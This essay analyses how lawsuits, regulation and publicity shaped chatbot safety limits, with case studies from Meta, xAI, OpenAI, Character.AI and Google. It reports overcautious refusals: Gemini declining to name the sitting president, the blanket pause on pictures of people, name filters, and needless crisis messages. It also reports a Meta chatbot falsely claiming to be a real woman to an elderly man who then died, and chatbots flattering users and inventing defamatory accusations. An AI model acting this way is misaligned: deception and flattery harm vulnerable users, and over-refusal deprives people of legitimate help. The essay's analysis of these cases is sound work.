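### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

In 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Reuters reported that the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

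The document is a rare record of a firm choosing to permit something, rather than of a filter making a mistake, because lawyers and an ethicist had approved the rule. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for launching digital companions too cautiously, and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

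Reuters asked Meta about the rules in early August 2025, and Meta had removed the passages on romance with children by the time the story appeared on 14 August. Its spokesman called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Later that month, after senators and state attorneys general protested, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

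Reuters also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had never fully recovered from a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there in March 2025 and died three days later. Four months after his death, Reuters found that the chatbot was still inviting users on dates.

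Meta kept its rules allowing chatbots to give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults, and would not say why the chatbots could claim to be human. The rules were stricter about famous people. The system had to refuse requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift, with a picture of her holding an enormous fish as a suggested alternative. Swift could easily have embarrassed or sued Meta, which a confused old man was unlikely to do.

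Concern about over-blocking can't explain why Meta let its chatbots claim to be human. Adults who enjoy romantic role play would lose very little if the chatbot said it was an AI when someone sincerely asked. Wongbandue's daughter, Julie, did not object to AI or even to flattery, but she thought her father would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't said it was real.

### Grok's sexualised pictures

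Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, mostly harmed people who were not using it. xAI had promoted Grok as less censored than its rivals and in August 2025 added a "spicy" setting for sexual images. In late December, xAI's social network, X, made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Many used it to undress women in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Some of the adults may have consented or may not have been real, but many victims found pictures of themselves in public replies.

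On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to use Grok's image tools in replies. This would have reduced the number of images and made requesters easier to trace, but it also meant that X was charging for the feature that was causing the harm. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced another investigation, and X said it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission began its own investigation later that month. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after the change, it still made many such pictures, even when they said the person had not agreed.

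The sequence of events closely fits the models. The women in the photographs couldn't protect themselves by leaving X, and X's customers were the people making the pictures. X gave up the feature only when governments threatened its business. The new limit blocks a few harmless edits, such as changing one's own holiday photograph, but that loss is so small compared with the humiliation of a faked sexual image that even a very strict threshold is easy to justify.

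### Laws and lawsuits in late 2026

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was the first companion chatbot law to cover suicide prevention in detail. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* summarises its main rules. Operators must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. When the user is a child, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours and keep sexual conduct out of the chats. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that they are not human.

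People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue, but the law gives no similar right to someone who gets a needless crisis message or loses access to a chatbot. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless developers could ensure that harmful conversations were impossible. In the US Senate, the proposed GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, and the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI products.

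Lawsuits against OpenAI have multiplied. Florida sued in June 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints over two days in October, eight of them from states. The private suits include three announced by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026), one over the death of a 15-year-old. A California court is handling many of the earlier private cases together. In November, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026), Google was sued over claims that its Gemini chatbot had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

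The states mainly allege that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were not. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people using ChatGPT. A firm can respond to a deception claim by making its product safer or by promising less, so these suits give OpenAI a weaker reason to change its thresholds than a product liability claim like Garcia's, unless the states also win orders that change how ChatGPT works.

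### What stricter limits cost users

The free speech group FIRE thinks lawsuits by adults will make chatbots worse for everyone. Its *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that developers would have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, treating all adults as if they were "on suicide watch". It points out that courts have long refused to hold musicians and broadcasters liable for how their audiences react.

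That comparison works for a chatbot that discusses suicide in a novel. It works less well for Nelson's case, because a song can't respond to a listener who has just described what he has taken. FIRE's worry is still reasonable, since a jury sees the conversation that ended in a death but not the millions in which the same openness helped someone.

Public Knowledge opposes broad bans on teenagers using chatbots because they deprive young people of a tool for learning and expression, and because a company that excludes minors can neglect the safety of everyone else. It preferred Character.AI's earlier approach of giving teenagers a more restrictive model. It also says that most damages would be a minor expense for a company as rich as OpenAI but could ruin a small developer of open-source models.

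Bereaved families answer that the companies have already had their chance to find a balance. In Tech Justice Law's announcement, a parent says that because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine." Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised Character.AI's ban, though the ban also raised doubts about how the company would check ages.

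Some invented numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a year of chatting is worth $100 to a teenager it doesn't harm, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million. Excluding all teenagers is then right if the chats would cause more than about one death a year per 100,000 teenagers, or 20 among 2 million. In December 2025, attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about at least six deaths across the industry. That suggests a ban is too strict, but six is a minimum and excludes self-harm and eating disorders. The $100 may also be far too high for teenagers who wished they could stop.

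The ban should also be compared with the restricted teen model it replaced, rather than with no protection. If that model already prevented most of the harm, the ban prevented little more but still took away all the benefit. Character.AI ran the teen model for about a year but has not published data on how well it worked.

Cutting teenagers off from chatbots can also harm them. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a Berkeley bioethics professor feared some teenagers might hurt themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked California to warn the public. One bereaved mother had seen something like withdrawal and grief in her son after she took away his phone. Character.AI gradually reduced the hours it allowed teenagers and gave them lists of mental health resources.

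Over-blocking also affects adults who are mistaken for minors. During the transition, Character.AI guessed users' ages from the type of character they chose, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, so an adult who liked cartoon characters might have been classed as a child. The company combined its own age model with outside checks such as Persona's, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. No error rates are available.

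### Crisis lines in place of help

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 who were not, so about seven in eight flags would be false alarms, such as people who were grieving, writing fiction or talking about the news.

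Whether that is too many depends on how the chatbot responds. If it adds a phone number and continues to help, most of the seven will hardly mind. If it ends the conversation, they lose much more, as does a suicidal person who was finding it useful to talk. But the milder response also has to prevent harm. If a crisis message burdens users a twentieth as much as ending the conversation and prevents only a twentieth as much harm, the best threshold is the same for both.

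A developer has reason to show a crisis-line message even when it does no good. The message costs almost nothing, and the company can point to it later in court, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. Such messages may therefore become too common while people in danger still get too little help. Refusal tests would miss this problem, because a model that never refuses, like most of those tested in *HealthBench-Psych*, can still give an impersonal reply with a phone number.

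### Whether lawsuits caused the new limits

The dates fit the idea that firms tighten their limits when harm becomes costly to them. They fit other explanations as well.

| Case | What exposed the problem | First tighter limit | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, minors | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Limits on sexual chats | Same day |
| OpenAI, flattery | Users' complaints, April 2025 | Withdrawal of the update | About three days |
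| Meta, romance with children | Questions from Reuters, August 2025 | Removal of the rules | Two weeks at most |
| OpenAI, self-harm | The Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls | About five weeks |
| Grok, sexualised images | Pictures on X, late December 2025 | Restriction to subscribers | About two weeks |

In three of the five cases, the company acted before anyone had sued over the problem in the table. Bad publicity, angry users or the threat of government action was apparently enough. Reputational damage is also part of a firm's internalised share, so these cases support the threshold rule, but they don't show that liability was necessary.

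Lawsuits also give firms information about harms. The Raine family's complaint contained months of conversations that perhaps nobody at OpenAI had read. A company that cared only about its users' welfare would also have tightened its limits after reading them. The same is true of Character.AI, unless the states are right that it already knew about the danger. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes the states' claim that the company marketed its chatbots as harmless "despite knowing" that they posed serious risks. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

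Meta's case partly avoids this difficulty. Reuters told Meta about the rules on children and about Wongbandue's death in the same month, so Meta learned at almost the same time that both problems were public. It changed the rules on children within days but kept the rules on romance with adults. Children are more vulnerable, which may justify some of the difference. But they also attract more attention from senators and attorneys general, which seems to better explain why Meta didn't even stop its chatbots from claiming to be human.

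None of these changes has a control group. A good comparison would need a similar companion app whose makers knew as much about the harm but had no reason to fear lawsuits, regulators or the press. By late 2025 every large American developer faced all three. No one measured how often these chatbots wrongly turned users away before and after the changes, so the evidence of over-blocking consists mainly of announcements and Altman's admission.

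From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports will let readers compare companies, but they won't show how many of the people referred were in danger.

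## Refusals about named people, elections and images of people

The economic models predict that developers will be strict about named people, partly because a false answer about a living person is easy to expose, unlike a companion chatbot's private conversations with a teenager. Wrong voting information and offensive pictures are just as easy to share, so the same prediction should hold for elections and images of people.

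### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that when ChatGPT tried to write the name "David Mayer", it gave an error message and ended the chat. They soon found five more names that did the same. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the cause was a hard-coded filter that stopped any reply containing a listed name.

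| Blocked name | Who it is | Known complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed it |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using European privacy law to delete ChatGPT's data on him |
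| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None |
| David Faber | American television presenter | None |
| David Mayer | Many people | None |

OpenAI told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy", but the company would not discuss individual cases (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, and it stopped blocking the name about a week after users began asking about it.

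The link between the complaints and the blocks is therefore an inference, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* criticised Ars Technica for treating it as known. The evidence for the link is strongest in Hood's case. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that April, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and users found his name blocked soon afterwards.

Suing OpenAI did not guarantee that ChatGPT would stop writing the plaintiff's name. It still wrote the name of the radio host Mark Walters after he sued in 2023. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that he never asked the company for a correction, which may explain why it did not block his name.

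The filter affected everyone who shared a blocked name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer, for example, could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, who works at the AI company Scale AI, showed that a blocked name hidden in faint letters in a picture could end someone else's chat. One David Mayer, a theatre historian who died in 2023, had spent years dealing with cancelled travel and frozen payments because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to its block.

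The block did not clearly help the people who complained. Turley objected to being "effectively erased", and told 404 Media, for *Not Just David Mayer*, that he had not sued. OpenAI had never contacted him. The filter covered the product that journalists and complainants were most likely to test, but not the software that other developers built with OpenAI's models, where a false accusation could do the same damage.

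Techdirt suggests that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats. If 10,000 chats a year mention a blocked name and each is worth one cent to OpenAI, the block costs it $100 a year, less than an hour of a lawyer's time. Zittrain saw a similar imbalance in Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove links about them. The forum discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer?* quotes his view that the incentives under that right are "clearly lopsided" towards removal.

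### What a false answer can cost in court

Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had received an answer from ChatGPT that falsely described Walters as accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds: the journalist had seen warnings about errors and could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

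The ruling on fault matters most for safety thresholds. In American law, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew ChatGPT made mistakes. Cason replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable however much care it took (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2025).

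Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had shown it led the industry in reducing errors, while Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, argues that this encourages other developers to work on accuracy too. If courts elsewhere follow the ruling, a developer can protect itself by making its model more accurate and has less reason to refuse questions about people.

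Later plaintiffs have done better, partly because they complained before suing. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over a false claim that he had joined the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled within about four months and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. He then sued Google over 22 answers, several of which contained invented accusations of sexual assault.

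Google's legal department had received two letters from Starbuck before any of those 22 answers appeared. In July, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026), partly because ignoring such warnings could be evidence of actual malice. But a Delaware plaintiff at this stage needs to show only that a claim is possible. Adams even accepted for now the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, though the chatbot may well have made that up.

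In September, a federal judge in Illinois let another claim against Google proceed. James Keene, an author who once worked undercover for the FBI, says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for three murders. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the judge, who distinguished the Walters case on the grounds that someone who searches for a person's net worth wants facts and has less reason to distrust the answer than a journalist who has chosen to use a chatbot and read its warnings.

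Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the best case. A Google AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and customers cancelled contracts, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. One contract was worth $150,000. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026, a federal court returned the case to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a deadline. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh considers the case stronger than earlier ones because the company is apparently not a public figure and seems able to prove financial loss.

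A German court went further, treating AI Overviews as Google's own statements and ordering the company to stop associating two Munich publishers with scams. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that Google plans to appeal and faces fines of up to $285,000 if it repeats the claims. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search tools will respond by leaving out the names of businesses when the information about them is uncertain.

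Google's behaviour so far doesn't fit that prediction. Keene says he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised each time. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that false statements about him continued until at least late September 2026. If he is right, Google did not do for him what OpenAI had done for Hood. It could have hidden the AI summary and still shown the ordinary search results.

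Google responded much faster to a complaint from a senator. In late October 2025, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said that Gemma, one of Google's openly published models, had generated a false rape accusation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, though developers could still use it in their own software. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions.

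The threat of lawsuits may be too small to make developers cautious about everyone. By June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) had counted only nine such lawsuits in American courts, against products with more than a billion users. Refusing every question about a living person would make a chatbot or search engine much less useful, whereas blocking a single name has almost no downside. Developers therefore seem strict about some people who complain and fairly lax about everyone else, including private citizens who don't know what others read about them in a chatbot's answers.

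### How a negligence rule could protect officials from criticism

American law makes it hard for officials to win defamation cases so that people can criticise them without fear. Volokh explains in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy) why this protection may not work for AI. A journalist knows whether a story is about a senator or a private citizen and can check stories about private citizens more carefully. An AI model probably can't make this distinction reliably, so precautions its developer takes to avoid negligence claims by private citizens may also soften its answers about officials.

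Suppose a developer earns half a cent from each answer about a named person. Expected damages are 10 cents for an answer about a private person and nothing for one about an official, and one question in ten is about a private person. A developer that can tell private people from officials will refuse only the questions about private people. One that can't will refuse every question, because answering them all would bring average damages of one cent per answer, twice what it earns. It would answer them all if fewer than one question in twenty were about a private person.

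The effect should be strongest for people who are little known but hold some power, such as school board members and local police chiefs, because a model could misclassify them as private citizens, which it would not do with the US president. Volokh also sees a good case for negligence liability, since other businesses have to pay for the damage they carelessly cause.

The Starbuck ruling may give officials another way to limit criticism. If ignoring a complaint can be evidence of actual malice, an official can increase a developer's legal risk just by sending one. The developer's cheapest response is to block the official's name, which also removes accurate answers about the official's record.

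### Gemini and elections

Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict which election questions its chatbot would answer, "out of an abundance of caution". The limits took effect in early 2024, a year of national elections in India, the United States and many other countries. When users asked about candidates or parties, the chatbot, by then called Gemini, told them to try Google Search instead.

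No single mistake prompted the policy. In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law after Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, but Google had announced the limits two months earlier. The risk of error was real, though. In a test published that February, American election officials and other experts judged about half of five leading models' answers to voting questions inaccurate.

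Google's limit was probably sensible for questions about where or when to vote. A wrong answer could keep someone from voting, while a user sent to Google Search loses only a few seconds. But the limit also covered basic facts about politicians. In March 2025, four months after the American election, the news site TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes refused to name the sitting president and vice president. Google said it was fixing this, but had not announced an end to the wider limit. A narrower limit was possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic had sent users to official sources for voting information in 2024 without refusing most other political questions.

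### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google added an image generator to Gemini. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and similarly unlikely pictures of popes and American founding fathers. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

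Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's head of search, explained the next day that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google had been trying to avoid the embarrassment of earlier image tools, which had often shown only white men when asked for a doctor or a chief executive.

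The pause covered far more pictures than the fault affected. If 1% of requests for pictures of people were historical and half of those came out badly, Google blocked 199 good pictures for every bad one. But Gemini's pictures earned the company very little, and each bad one could make headlines. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 4.4% on 26 February, cutting its market value by roughly $90 billion, while the wider market barely moved.

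The pictures probably did not do $90 billion of damage to anyone. Investors may have seen them as a sign that Google was falling behind in AI, and the shares recovered within a month. Even so, the fall in the share price shows how much a firm can lose over an error that breaks no law and gives nobody grounds to sue. The episode also complicates the prediction, because Gemini's refusals to draw white people were part of what angered users, and users could easily screenshot this over-blocking too.

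A Google executive said the feature would return within weeks, but it took six months. It returned in late August 2024, at first only for paying subscribers, and would not make realistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Gemini has since become much more permissive. Its newer image models, which Google calls Nano Banana, create pictures of people and edit users' own photographs. In December 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that one of these models had produced convincing pictures for all 30 false news claims it was given, some of which involved public figures.

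### Which blocks lasted

| Block | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| "David Mayer" in ChatGPT | About a week after users noticed |
| All pictures of people in Gemini | Six months for subscribers |
| Election questions in Gemini | At least a year |
| "Brian Hood" in ChatGPT | At least a year and a half |

The pause on pictures was a temporary fix because Google wanted to sell the feature and its rivals already offered it. Removing the block on "David Mayer" was easy because nobody had asked for the block and the publicity was embarrassing. The other two blocks hurt their companies less. Few people ask about an Australian mayor, and users whom Gemini sends to Google Search stay with Google. Removing either block would also have exposed the company to a new complaint if the old mistake recurred.

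### When refusing became costly

Some developers have loosened political limits, which the models would not have predicted. In the month before the 2024 American election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates. In March 2025, OpenAI began allowing pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out. Joanne Jang, who then led model behaviour at OpenAI, described this as a move from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. An opt-out handles complaints better than a hidden name filter because it lets the person depicted decide.

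Meta loosened its limits the following month. It said its Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. xAI was already promoting Grok as less censored than its rivals. Either competition for users or a wish to please the new Trump administration could explain all of this.

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its examples of bias included Gemini's historical pictures, without naming Google, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. The order made some refusals directly costly, because a supplier that breaks the rules and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for the removal of its model. The White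 House budget office issued detailed guidance that December.

The order can't have caused the changes at OpenAI and Meta, which came months earlier. It also gives developers only a weak reason to refuse less often overall, because it is mainly aimed at unequal treatment. A model that declined to praise any racial group, or to discuss any candidate, might satisfy the neutrality rule as well as one that answered every such question. Little money was directly at stake at first. In August 2025, Google offered Gemini to federal agencies for 47 cents per agency. But developers hoped for much larger government contracts later, and an accusation of bias from the White House could also hurt them with other customers.
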